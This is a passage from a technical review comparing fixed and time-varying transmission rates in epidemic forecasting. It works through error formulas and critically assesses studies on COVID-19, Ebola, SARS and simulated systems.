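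In an epidemic model, the critique applies much more to contacts than to biology. The recovery rate of an untreated patient does not depend on what the government announces, but k may. Suppose k was 0.05 while a government closed restaurants whenever deaths rose, and the government now promises never to close them again. Without closures, k might fall to 0.02, which would raise the plateau from 10 deaths a day to 25. But people who no longer expect closures might become more careful and keep k where it was, and it is impossible to tell which would happen from data collected under the old policy.

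Lucas's remedy is to estimate how people's responses vary with the policy. This requires policies that follow rules people understand and data collected under more than one such rule, both of which are rare in epidemics.

In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) give a language model the current rules, the state of the epidemic and a diary of someone's contacts from before the pandemic, and ask which contacts that person would keep. The answers set the contact rates in an epidemic model, whose predictions go back to the language model for the next week.

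They tested this on 13 four-week forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in France from September to December 2020. The average score was 1,298 (lower is better). The same epidemic model averaged 2,443 when contacts were held at their latest level, estimated from mobility data. The largest errors came in October, just before the second national lockdown, because the forecasts assumed that the existing rules would continue. The language models' training data probably included accounts of how France reacted to these lockdowns, so the models may do worse with a new disease or an untried policy.

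### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People can also respond to a forecast, not just to deaths that have already happened. Suppose there will be 100 deaths a day next month if nobody reacts, and publishing a forecast of F deaths reduces the number to

100 / (1 + 0.02F).

Suppose 100 people would die each day if no forecast were published, and publishing a forecast of F daily deaths makes people more cautious, which reduces daily deaths to 100 / (1 + 0.02F). If the forecaster publishes 100, only 33 people die each day. The forecast looks badly wrong, although it was right about what would have happened without it. A forecast of 50 would come true, because 100 / (1 + 0.02 × 50) = 50, but the forecaster has to know how the public will react to find that number. More people would also die than if the forecaster had published 100.

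An optimistic forecast can fail in the same way. Weitz and colleagues describe the model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation as a key influence on US state and national policy in 2020. Its early versions assumed that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen. Officials who lifted restrictions because of this forecast would have slowed the decline it predicted.

Some models already allow for effects of this kind. Buonomo and Della Marca (2020), in *Effects of information-induced behavioural changes during the COVID-19 lockdowns*, let contact rates in Italy depend on information and rumours about the epidemic, which could include a published forecast. Measuring a forecast's effect is much harder, because nobody can observe the same epidemic without the forecast. The same difficulty applies to the 2014 Ebola projection.

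### Do response rules stay constant?

Critics of feedback models can object that k will drift too, as people tire of precautions, get used to a level of deaths that once frightened them, or learn safer ways to meet. The forecaster would then have replaced one changing coefficient with another.

There is good evidence for such drift. If people responded only to current deaths, they would move about least when deaths were highest. Weitz and colleagues found that in most of the 17 US states they examined, mobility began to rise before deaths peaked. They suggest fatigue as the reason, and their model reproduces the pattern when it includes fatigue. In the model, deaths surged again unless it also included lasting changes, such as mask wearing, that make each contact safer.

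*Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (Omori, Ito and colleagues, 2026) included habituation in a model where people respond to the logarithm of reported cases. The model fitted COVID-19 cases in 2020 better than models based on policy or mobility in all seven regions studied, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But late in the year it predicted a resurgence in Hong Kong and Qatar that did not happen. The team thinks contact tracing and quarantine, which the model leaves out, kept transmission down.

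The payoffs in the model by Hong and colleagues also shifted as data accumulated. In California, b₀ went from −0.32 with 90 days of data to 0.54 with 150, which changed the prediction from a single peak to a series of shrinking waves. Some of this shift may be estimation error, because 90 days contain little information about how people behave after a peak, and a forecaster at the time could not have distinguished that error from a real change in the payoffs.

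Drift matters less if the forecaster keeps re-estimating the rule. Rahmandad and colleagues re-estimated it every week, so k only had to stay roughly constant over each forecast, not the whole pandemic. Fitted this way, SEIRb beat the median forecast, which suggests that the response to deaths changed more slowly than transmission did.

Few other studies can confirm this. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with behavioural feedback, which found that 68% of the studies fitted their models to data but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened. They also cite research showing that different response rules can fit the same data about equally well but imply different reproduction numbers.

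## How long a fixed rate stays accurate

A constant rate only has to be accurate until the forecast ends. The faster the true rate moves away from it, the sooner it becomes inaccurate. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate how long the constant rate will stay accurate.

### Steady drift

Suppose β falls by c per day. A forecaster knows today's β and today's number of infectious people exactly, and holds β constant. After t days the held rate is too high by ct, and so is the growth rate, β − γ. These errors add up in the logarithm of infections, so after h days:

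error in log infections = ∫ ct dt, from 0 to h = ch²/2

forecast / truth = exp(ch²/2)

With c = 0.005, as in the running example, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.13 after 7 days, 1.63 after 14 and 7.1 after 28. These factors don't depend on the recovery rate or the starting value of β. If β rises by c per day instead of falling, the forecast is too low by the same factors. Forecasts of new infections per day are less accurate, because the forecaster multiplies the wrong number of infectious people by the wrong β. If β starts at 0.2 and falls by c per day, they are too high by a factor of 2.5 after 14 days.

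Solving for h shows how long the error stays below a chosen factor k:

h = √(2 ln k / c)

| Drift in β per day, c | Days until wrong by a factor of 1.2 | By 1.5 | By 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| 0.005 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.02 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Because of the square root, a drift that is four times slower only doubles the usable horizon.

Temfack and Wyse probably made this error in a forecast for Ireland. Their 14-day forecast from 17 July 2022 held β at its last value, although β was still falling from a peak in June. The forecast was slightly too high, and its 95% intervals contained only 11 of the 14 daily counts in two of the four age groups, and 12 and 13 in the others. They suggest that holding β fixed partly explains the mismatch, but 14 days per group is very little evidence.

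A sudden change in the rate harms a forecast more than a gradual drift because the full error applies from the first day. One week after Germany's rate fell from 0.43 to 0.25 per day in early March 2020, a forecast that held the old rate would have been too high by a factor of exp(0.18 × 7), or 3.5. A model with a changing rate would have had the same problem if the forecaster had run it the day before the drop. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) compared forecasts made just before a sharp rise in transmission by an SEIR model, a statistical model and a combination of the two. None anticipated the rise, since the data showed no sign of it yet.

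### Random drift

A rate can also wander without a trend. In the random walk for log β, each daily step changes β by about β₀σε, where β₀ is today's value. A step on day s affects the growth rate for the remaining h − s days, so it moves log infections by about β₀σε(h − s). The steps are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of log infections ≈ (β₀σ)² ∫ (h − s)² ds, from 0 to h = (β₀σ)² h³/3

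With β₀ = 0.3 and σ = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.16 at 7 days, 0.45 at 14 and 1.28 at 28. A typical error is therefore a factor of 1.2, 1.6 and 3.6. (The 28-day figure is only approximate.)

These errors are about as large as those from a steady drift of 0.005, but here no rule based on the past gives a better central forecast than holding the last value.

### Old data

Case counts lag behind infections, so nobody knows today's β. If the latest usable data describe infections ten days ago, a 14-day forecast has to cover 24 days:

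exp(0.005 × 24²/2) = 4.2

The delay raises the 14-day error factor from 1.63 to 4.2. The estimate of today's infections is already too high by a factor of 1.28, so this forecaster cannot stay within 20% at any horizon. If another source, such as a survey, gave today's infections correctly but β was still ten days old, the 14-day factor would be 3.3. For the random walk, the same delay raises the 14-day standard deviation from 0.45 to 1.02.

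A ten-day delay in detecting a turning point is realistic. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* studied the 2003 Toronto outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, by fitting growth curves to the cases available at each date. This method could have detected the outbreak's three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they appeared in the case curve. The paper dates the first two turns in the actual spread about five days before they appeared in the case curve, so the full delays would have been about 15 and 10 days.

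Averaging also makes a rate more out of date. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a textbook that covers changing coefficients in economics, notes that an estimate from the last W periods is centred about W/2 periods in the past. For an epidemic forecaster who knows today's infections, this lag adds chW/2 to the log error. Using a two-week average for a two-week forecast therefore doubles the log error from 0.49 to 0.98, which makes the forecast too high by a factor of 2.7.

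### An upper limit on the error

The formulas so far apply to the early stage of an epidemic. *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning* (Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi, 2026) gives a limit for mechanistic models in general. Its method learns a system's equations from data, lets some coefficients change over time, and forecasts those coefficients from the weather.

Let the real system follow dx/dt = f(t, x) and the forecast follow dx̂/dt = f̂(t, x̂), both from the same starting point. The limit needs two assumptions:

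1. The real system is not too sensitive. If two states differ by some amount, their speeds differ by at most L times that amount.
2. The forecast equations are nearly right. For any state and time within the horizon H, the forecast speed differs from the true speed by at most δ.

The error at any time up to H is then at most

(δ/L) (exp(LH) − 1).

The proof splits the difference between the two speeds into two parts. One part arises because the real system and the forecast are by now in different states, and it is at most L times the current error, e. The other arises because the equations differ, and it is at most δ. The error therefore grows no faster than

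de/dt = Le + δ.

Starting from zero, the solution of this equation is the formula above. (Mathematicians call this step Grönwall's inequality.)

The number δ combines two errors. The first would remain even with the best possible coefficients, because the terms in the equations do not quite match the real system. The second is the largest error in the forecast coefficients, multiplied by the size of their terms.

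The limit is correct but can be very loose. The table gives errors for the held-rate forecast from day 20 of the running example, when β is still falling, as multiples of the present number of infectious people.

| Days ahead | Actual error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| 28 | 0.86 | 49 |

The limit grows so fast because it assumes that the two trajectories separate at the maximum rate throughout. In this example the true infections are falling, which cannot be represented by the single number L.

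### The theorem in favour of changing coefficients

Chakraborty and colleagues use the limit to compare constant and changing coefficients. They choose the constant whose largest distance from the true coefficient over the forecast horizon is smallest, then use the same criterion to choose a step function with a separate value for each of m intervals. If the true coefficient changes continuously and m is large enough, the step function comes closer to it, which gives it a smaller δ and therefore a smaller upper limit.

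Suppose β falls steadily from 0.2 to 0.13 over the next 14 days. The best constant is 0.165, with a largest error of 0.035. Using a separate value for each week, 0.1825 and then 0.1475, halves the largest error to 0.0175. With m values, each covering an equal share of the 14 days, the largest error is 0.035/m.

The proof is sound, but a smaller upper limit on the error does not guarantee a smaller error. A changing rate forecast that follows the true decline but is always 0.02 too high has a smaller maximum gap from the true rate than the constant 0.165, which is off by up to 0.035. Yet the changing forecast overestimates infections on day 14 by 32%, while the constant gives exactly the right number because its early and late errors cancel. The constant is more accurate from day 7 onwards.

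The theorem also assumes coefficients that no forecaster has, because the best constant and the best step function both depend on the true β over the next two weeks, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict. More intervals could only help if future β were known, but when β is estimated from noisy data, each extra interval leaves fewer observations for estimating each value. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that accuracy depends on how well the coefficients are forecast, and that constants can suffice over short horizons when a system's interactions barely change.

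### The condition that matters in practice

While nearly everyone is susceptible, the error in log infections after h days is

h × (average forecast β − average true β),

with both averages taken over the h days. A changing rate therefore improves the forecast for day h only if its average over the horizon is closer to the true average than the constant is.

In the example, the true average over the next 14 days is 0.165, so a held rate of 0.2 is 0.035 too high. A forecaster who instead extends a decline of b per day gets an average of 0.2 − 7b, which is more accurate than holding the rate if b is between 0 and 0.01. Extending a trend therefore beats holding the rate when the estimated slope has the right sign and is less than twice the true slope.

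Hossain and Alam (2026), in *Fractional-Order Hybrid SIR Forecasting of COVID-19 in Bangladesh and the United States*, compared two ways of setting β on 27 weekly forecast dates between April and October 2021. They calculated β from reported cases, then either held it at the mean of its last seven values or predicted it with a linear regression on those values. The table gives the average percentage error.

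| Target | Bangladesh, held | Bangladesh, predicted | US, held | US, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed daily cases, 7 days | 22.5 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Smoothed daily cases, 14 days | 35.9 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| Total for the next 7 days | 35.9 | 23.1 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Raw daily cases, 7 days | 43.2 | 30.6 | 64.9 | 67.5 |

Predicting the rate clearly helped in Bangladesh. In the United States it helped only slightly, and on the raw daily reports, which vary widely by day of the week, the held rate was a little better. Smoothing makes the target easier to predict, because each value is a seven-day average and tomorrow's average includes six days the forecaster has already seen. Weekly totals don't overlap in this way, and predicting the rate still helped in Bangladesh when they were used. Some of that gain may arise because the held rate is older, centred about three days before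 the latest estimate.

### Bias from ignoring drift, variance from estimating it

Holding the rate fixed biases the forecast of log infections by ch²/2, with the same sign whenever β drifts in the same direction. Estimating the drift removes this bias but adds a random error, typically sh²/2, where s is the standard error of the estimated slope. Estimating the drift therefore reduces the error on average only if s is smaller than the drift c. The horizon h affects the size of both errors but not which is larger.

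Real forecasters also have to estimate today's level and rate, and the next table includes the errors in those estimates. It compares two forecasters whose daily counts have random errors of 10%. One fits a straight line to the logarithm of the counts, which amounts to assuming a constant β. The other fits a parabola, which lets β change at a steady pace. Both extend their fits, and the table shows typical error factors for infections 14 days ahead.

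| Days of data | Constant β, true drift 0.005 | Constant β, true drift 0.001 | Drift estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 23 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 21 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 28 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

With only a week of data, estimating the drift gives much worse forecasts than holding β constant. If β drifts quickly, estimating the drift gives better forecasts after about two weeks. If it drifts slowly, a constant β does as well or better until about the fourth week. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that β has drifted at a steady pace and will continue to do so for two more weeks.

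When the true rate changes quickly, a fixed rate works best with a window of about a week. *TW-SIR* tested a range of window lengths on COVID-19 in seven countries and Beijing, and forecast errors were smallest with windows of four to seven days.

Parag and Donnelly (2020), in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*, propose a way to choose the window length, k, from the data. For each candidate k, they predict each past day's count from the k days before it and record the probability the prediction gave to the actual count. They add up the negative logarithms of these probabilities and pick the k with the lowest total. If they instead picked the k that best fit the counts inside the window, they would always favour the shortest window.

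The method was tested on simulated 200-day epidemics with stable, seasonal and suddenly changing transmission. The window it selected came close to minimising the share of next-day counts that fell outside the 95% prediction intervals. Windows that were too long produced systematic errors and narrow intervals. However, like the likelihood, the method tests predictions only one step ahead.

Forecasters sometimes can't estimate a drift in a rate until it is too late to be useful. Neri, Cook and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Analysis for Inference of an Emerging Epidemic*, studied citrus canker, a bacterial disease, using 24 monthly records of which trees were infected among nearly 18,000 at four sites around Miami. When they assumed a constant infection rate, adding months of data narrowed the forecast intervals but made the overestimates larger. A declining rate was the natural way to correct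 this, but they could estimate the decline reliably only after at least 12 months, when most of its value for planning had gone. Forecasts improved greatly when the team supplied the main weather trend or the main storms in advance, information no forecaster would have had at the time.

### Conditions that favour a constant

The error depends on ch², so it stays small when the drift is slow and the horizon is short. A drift of 0.001 per day over two weeks gives an error of only 10%, and one of 0.005 over a week gives 13%. Very fast drivers can also cause little error if their effects average out. If β swings by 0.05 above and below its mean in a weekly cycle, a forecast that uses the mean is never off by more than about 12%, however long it runs. If the same swing took a year, a forecast of a few months would be badly wrong.

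Some systems also correct errors by themselves. Suppose people grow more careful as infections rise, so that the growth rate falls by 0.1 per day for each unit of log infections, and that the model includes this response. If the forecaster's growth rate is otherwise 0.035 too high, the error e in log infections follows

de/dt = 0.035 − 0.1e.

The error levels off at 0.35, so the forecast is too high by at most a factor of 1.42. Without the feedback, the factor would be 2.7 after 28 days and would keep growing. The upper limit from Chakraborty and colleagues does not account for this effect of the feedback, because L measures only how strongly a difference affects the speeds, not whether the difference shrinks or grows.

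Scarce data are the other main reason to keep a rate fixed. *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* derives the smallest error that any estimate of the reproduction number can have under the renewal formula, assuming that chance alone causes the scatter in the counts. The relative error is at least one divided by the square root of the expected number of cases in the window, which is 10% for 100 cases and 20% for 25.

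In the running example, R falls by 0.175 per week. An analyst comparing two successive weeks near R = 1 needs about 65 cases in each week for that fall to equal its standard error, and about 260 for it to be twice the standard error. These figures assume less variation than real counts show, so the true requirements are higher. A forecaster for a district with ten cases a week is unlikely to be able to measure the drift, and may do better to borrow an estimate from a larger region or assume no change.

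### Peaks that are hard to predict even with constant rates

A forecast can fail even if every rate is constant. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, show this with an SIR model in which susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. All the coefficients are constant after the lockdown begins. Growth slows as more people enter confinement, until the share of susceptible people outside it settles at p/(p + q). Infections peak and decline only if that share is small enough. Otherwise they slow down for a while and then go on growing exponentially at a lower rate. (The model ignores the loss of susceptible people through infection, which would eventually end the epidemic.)

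Early in an epidemic, a curve that will flatten looks like one that will keep growing exponentially. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to active cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020, and it matched the data well. The 95% interval for future cases ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, and the estimated probability of a peak was only 26%. Active cases peaked around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the low probability may have been reasonable for the measures in force until then.

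The running example shows why the timing of the peak is so sensitive to c. The peak comes (β − γ)/c days after day 0, which is 0.1/0.005 = 20 days. If c is 0.007, the peak comes after 14 days, and if c is 0.003, it comes after 33. Yet on day 7 the number of infectious people differs by only about 10% between these two cases, which ordinary reporting noise could hide.

Better data do not fully solve the problem. Castro and colleagues generated complete, error-free data from their own model, with settings that left 10% of susceptible people outside confinement in the long run, too many for control, which required less than 5%. When they fitted the model to the growth phase of these data, it still produced a wide range of possible futures and a 3% chance that the lockdown would work. Exact data from a known equation should determine its few constants, so the remaining spread probably arises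 because the fitting method allows for noise even when there is none. The result is therefore less absolute than the abstract's opening answer, "No, they can't", although any fit to real data must allow for a little noise.

The end of the epidemic was no easier to predict. Even with data up to three weeks after the peak, estimates of when Spain would fall below 1,000 active cases spanned about three months. Adding data did not always narrow the forecasts. Castro and colleagues conclude that such models can give only probabilistic forecasts beyond a short horizon.

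Letting β vary would not remove this uncertainty, which arises because several sets of constants fit the data equally well. A changing rate corrects a bias, but in the Spanish case the forecaster would have to estimate how β was changing, along with p and q, from the same four weeks of data.

Chance also limits forecasts, even when the forecaster knows every rate exactly. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers outbreaks that are bound to die out because R is below 1. The standard deviation of the final size is larger than its mean unless people recover or leave the infectious group at least 2.41 times as fast as they infect others. With R = 0.5, a single case leads to an outbreak of two people on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models* likewise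 finds that SIR forecasts are uncertain even with fixed rates and a known starting point. This uncertainty shrinks relative to the mean as case numbers grow. Starting from 100 cases with R = 0.5, the standard deviation is only 12% of the mean, so in a large epidemic errors in the rate matter far more than chance.

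## Fixed and changing rates compared on data

A fair test of a changing rate runs the same model with and without it and scores both versions on later data. Funk and colleagues did this for Ebola in the Western Area of Sierra Leone, where transmission fell almost continuously for six months, and the fixed rate did clearly worse. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose theorem favours changing coefficients, tried their own method on four data sets, and on some of them the fixed rate did about as well.

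### Ebola in Western Area

The outbreak lasted 27 weeks. For each week from the third on, Funk and colleagues fitted an SEIR model to the cases reported so far, with log β following a daily random walk, and ran it forward. They compared its forecasts with those of three simpler models:

- an SEIR model with a fixed transmission rate
- a no-change model, which expects weekly cases to stay at their present level
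- the purely statistical AR(1) model

The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the median forecast and the weekly count. It ignores the forecast's stated uncertainty, so the researchers also tested calibration. For each forecast, they calculated the probability it gave to values below the observed count. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the count falls in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution a tenth of the time. A statistical test gives a p-value for how compatible the probabilities are with an even spread. They took a p-value of 0.1 or more to mean no evidence of poor calibration, and 0.01 or less to mean good evidence of it.

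| Model | Absolute error, 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | Calibration p, 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR, changing rate (best variant) | 42 | 65 | 93 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| SEIR, fixed rate | 130 | 160 | 210 | 0.03 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| AR(1) | 43 | 60 | 73 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| No change | 47 | 61 | 71 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The fixed rate had by far the largest error at every horizon. Its forecasts were also very wide. One week ahead, their typical spread was 340 cases, compared with 91 for the changing rate, and they were still poorly calibrated.

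The fixed rate compares better on another measure, the Dawid–Sebastiani score, where lower is better. This score divides each miss by the forecast's own standard deviation, squares the result and adds a penalty that grows slowly with the forecast's width. Very wide forecasts are therefore penalized little for large misses. Both SEIR models scored 12 two weeks ahead, but at three weeks the fixed-rate model scored 13 and the other 15. A hospital planner would probably care more about the absolute error.

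One week ahead, the model with the changing rate had about the same error as the two models without any epidemiology, AR(1) and no change. From two weeks on, its error was higher than theirs. The ranked probability score, which takes the whole forecast into account, gives a similar result. It is the average distance between random draws from the forecast and the actual count, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Two weeks ahead, the score was 50 for the changing rate, 43 for AR(1) and 48 for no change. Three weeks ahead, the differences were larger, with scores of 81, 53 and 60.

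The changing-rate model did worse because it forecast too many cases. On average, about 60% of its forecast probability lay above the actual count at two weeks and about 72% at five weeks. Funk and colleagues attribute this to the log scale for β and the lack of a downward trend in the forecast. The missing trend is the better explanation, since the log scale hardly affects the median.

Its advantage was in calibration, where it was the only model to pass the test at two weeks. The evidence for this is thin because there were only 23 two-week forecasts and neighbouring ones overlap, so the test could detect only severe problems. Funk and colleagues also note that an even spread is necessary for good calibration but does not guarantee it.

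### Held, averaged or still wandering

The team tried 16 ways of turning the same weekly fits into forecasts. They held β constant, averaged it over two or three weeks, or let it vary randomly. They started each forecast from either the last data point or the one before, and either kept or removed the noise from chance in transmission and errors in reporting.

Holding β at its last value and continuing its random walk performed almost equally well. The p-values at one, two and three weeks were 0.26, 0.14 and 0.03 for the held rate and 0.28, 0.10 and 0.02 for the walk. The results were probably close because β was already very uncertain when the forecasts began. Even in the final fit, which used all the data, the 90% interval for the reproduction number in early November ran from 0.4 to 3.7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.68 in log β. With σ = 0.05 per day, two more weeks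 of random steps would raise that standard deviation only to 0.70.

Averaging the transmission rate over recent weeks made calibration worse. The p-value for two-week forecasts fell from 0.14 to 0.03 with a two-week average, and below 0.01 with a three-week average. Nouvellet and colleagues did well with averages in the simulated Ebola challenge, but in Western Area transmission fell nearly all the time, so the averages were too high. Starting the forecasts a week earlier also worsened calibration.

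All eight variants that kept the noise were poorly calibrated at every horizon, with p-values of 0.02 or less. This is odd, since real case counts contain noise. A likely explanation is that the uncertainty in β already made the forecasts wide enough, and the extra noise made them too wide. If so, the best variants are well calibrated partly because they overstate the uncertainty in β and omit the uncertainty in reporting, and these two errors cancel.

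The eight variants included the one the team had published during the epidemic. They found that the ranking hardly changed after the first weeks, so they could have spotted the problem and switched variants if they had scored their forecasts as they made them. They had at least published nothing beyond three weeks ahead, and no variant was well calibrated at four weeks.

The fixed rate was fitted to the whole outbreak. The comparison leaves out a constant rate fitted only to the last few weeks, which would have been much harder to beat.

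### Learning the equations as well as the rates

Funk and colleagues knew which equations they wanted and let one coefficient change. Chakraborty and colleagues start from a list of possible terms and let the data choose among them. For an SIR epidemic with two measured quantities, the list appears to be a constant, S, I, S², SI and I². The true equation in their simulation is

dI/dt = β(t) S I − 0.2 I

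so a perfect method would give SI the coefficient β, give I the coefficient −0.2 and drop everything else. (Their β is per person, so there is no division by N.) The procedure has five steps:

1. Smooth each series with a moving average over 30 points, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and estimate its slope at each time.
2. Regress the slope on all the terms over the whole training period. Drop any term with a coefficient below 0.001 and refit, until the coefficients settle. The result is the fixed model.
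3. Rank the surviving terms by their correlation with the slope. Let the coefficients of the top few change, along with the constant term, and refit them in one short window after another.
4. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each changing coefficient from temperature, humidity, wind speed and rainfall.
5. Run the equations forward for 30 days with the predicted coefficients.

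The team chose the window length, from 7 to 28 days, and the number of changing coefficients by validation. They forecast 30-day blocks just before the test period with every combination and kept the one with the lowest average error.

Two of the data sets are simulations lasting 1,500 days, each repeated at five noise levels. One is an SIR epidemic whose transmission rate follows a mixture of yearly and half-yearly waves. The other is a consumer–resource system, such as predators and prey, in which every rate is constant. The third contains daily carbon dioxide and methane concentrations at two air-monitoring stations in Alberta's oil sands region from 2019 to 2024. The fourth is a monthly average of cyanobacteria counts from 78 lakes and reservoirs in Alberta. Each test covered five 30-day blocks, or five monthly values for the cyanobacteria.

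The table gives the average absolute error. Because the team rescaled every series, an error of 10% means 10% of the series' full range, which can be far more than 10% of the actual value when that value is low.

| Series | Fit, fixed | Fit, changing | Forecast, fixed | Forecast, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, susceptible | 29.7% | 0.9% | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| SIR, infected | 29.9% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
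| Consumer | 21.5% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Resource | 31.1% | 2.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Carbon dioxide | 16.9% | 1.4% | – | 10.4% |
| Methane | 9.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 12.0% |
| Cyanobacteria | 3.53% | 3.51% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

Letting the coefficients change over time cut the fitting error by a factor of about 5 to 33 in every case except the cyanobacteria. Forecasts improved much less. Forecast error fell by about four percentage points for the SIR epidemic and by half for methane, and stayed practically the same for the consumer–resource system and the cyanobacteria.

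The paper reports that the fixed model's forecast errors on the two gases ranged from 6% to 27%, but it gives no average for carbon dioxide. Since the fixed model's error on methane averaged 24.5%, the 6% is almost certainly for carbon dioxide at one of the stations. The changing model's error on carbon dioxide there was at least 10%, so the fixed model was probably more accurate in that case.

### Constant rates that seemed to change

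The consumer–resource result is the most instructive, because nothing in that system changes except the two populations. With R for the resource and C for the consumer, the resource grows by 0.1R per day, and the consumers eat

0.005 R C / (1 + 0.001 R).

Even so, letting the coefficients change cut the fitting error from 21.5% to 1.9% for the consumer and from 31.1% to 2.5% for the resource. The changing coefficients must therefore have compensated for something else.

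The fraction in the formula is an obvious candidate. It makes consumption level off when the resource is plentiful, and a list of simple products such as RC cannot reproduce that exactly. A coefficient on RC that falls whenever R is high could replace the fraction. But the effect is small with these numbers. In the simulation without noise, the resource peaks at about 25 in the first cycle and rises only slowly after that. At R = 25, the fraction lowers consumption by 2.4%. The effect could be larger in the noisy runs, where the populations may swing further.

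Smoothing probably distorts the coefficients more. Suppose R is 20 and C is 10 in the first half of a smoothing window, and R is 10 and C is 30 in the second half. The average of RC is 250, but the product of the two averages is 15 × 20 = 300. A regression on the smoothed data would therefore underestimate the consumption coefficient by about a sixth in this window. The error would differ at other points in the cycle, so a constant coefficient would appear to change.

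Small timing errors also add up. The populations cycle about every four months, and a 2% error in the cycle length puts the model a fifth of a cycle out of step after ten cycles. If the team ran the fixed equations through the whole training period, this drift would explain why the fixed model fitted the past so badly but still forecast the next month to within about 5%. A 30-day forecast starts from the correct populations and is too short for the model to drift far out of step.

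Validation allowed only one or two coefficients to change in each of this system's 25 test blocks, and one of them was always the constant term. For forecasts of infections in the SIR epidemic, it allowed all six to change in 20 of the 25 blocks. Validation therefore distinguished a system with constant rates from one with a changing rate, even though both would have appeared to need changing rates from the fitting errors alone.

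### Weather that had nothing to do with transmission

The SIR result is weaker evidence for time-varying coefficients than it seems. The random forest predicts the coefficients from weather, but the simulated weather appears unrelated to the transmission rate. The formula for β contains only waves and small random fluctuations, while each weather variable is simulated from a long-run mean, a pull towards it and separate random noise, with no seasonal cycle.

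A random forest trained on irrelevant inputs can do little better than predict roughly the average of the coefficients in its training data. The "changing" forecast for the SIR epidemic was therefore close to a forecast with constant coefficients, estimated in a different way. Its lower error, 10% instead of 14%, can't reflect an ability to predict β.

One possible reason for the gain is that a single regression over the whole period distorts the coefficients. Susceptible people become scarce after β has been high, so S and β are correlated, and the estimated effect of S in a model with a constant β will include some of the effect of β. Estimating the coefficients in short windows and then averaging them would avoid some of this distortion.

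The average difference of four points could also be due to chance. It is not large given that the changing model's errors in infections ranged from 0.7% to 26% across the 25 blocks. Those blocks amount to little more than five separate tests, because the five noise levels share the same underlying waves in β. The paper lists errors block by block only for the changing model, so a reader cannot check how often it was more accurate than the fixed model.

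The team also compared their method with two pure machine-learning models, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees. Both had errors of about 21% on the SIR epidemic and 16–19% on the consumer–resource system. But their only input was the weather, which was irrelevant in the simulations, while the equation-based models started each forecast from the current values of S and I, or of R and C. These results therefore can't be used to judge machine learning in general. On the cyanobacteria, where the inputs were real measurements, the neural network had the lowest error, at 2.2%.

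### Methane, and settings chosen after the event

Halving the error for methane on real data is a meaningful gain, but it is limited evidence about changing rates. The forecasts appear to have used measured weather from the month they were predicting, which would not be available in a real forecast. The equations are also hardly mechanistic, since they are sums of products of weather variables, a gas concentration and the amount of diluent that mining companies lost, and most of the coefficients have no physical meaning.

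At one of the stations, the windows selected by validation were seven days long, with 96 to 99 changing coefficients. Seven daily values cannot determine that many coefficients. Infinitely many combinations fit them perfectly, and the regression returns one with small values, so a fitting error of 2% is easy to reach. The methane forecasts were also uneven, with errors between 4% and 16% in most of the ten blocks, but 25% in one and 37% in another.

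Chakraborty and colleagues report a second set of forecast errors, for what they call the optimal configuration. For each test block, they tried every combination of window length and number of changing coefficients and kept the one with the lowest error on that same block.

| Series | Settings from validation | Settings chosen on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| SIR, infected | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Consumer | 3.9% | 1.3% |
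| Resource | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Carbon dioxide | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| Methane | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| Cyanobacteria | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The abstract gives a forecast error "below 6%", which matches only the second column. A forecaster could not have achieved these errors, because choosing the settings requires knowing the outcome. Each simulated system has 24 combinations of settings, and the gases have several hundred, so one combination will usually come close by luck. The error fell by half or more even for the consumer–resource system, where no coefficient really changes.

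The team takes the gap as a sign that better validation could find better settings. But the chosen settings follow little pattern. For methane at one station, the best number of changing coefficients in five consecutive months was 4, 3, 15, 36 and 81. The number would vary less if it depended on a stable property of the gas.

The study also lacks a baseline forecast that keeps the coefficients at their values from the latest window. This baseline would have required no weather data or random forest, and it would have shown whether predicting the coefficients improves the forecast.

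### Influenza in the United States

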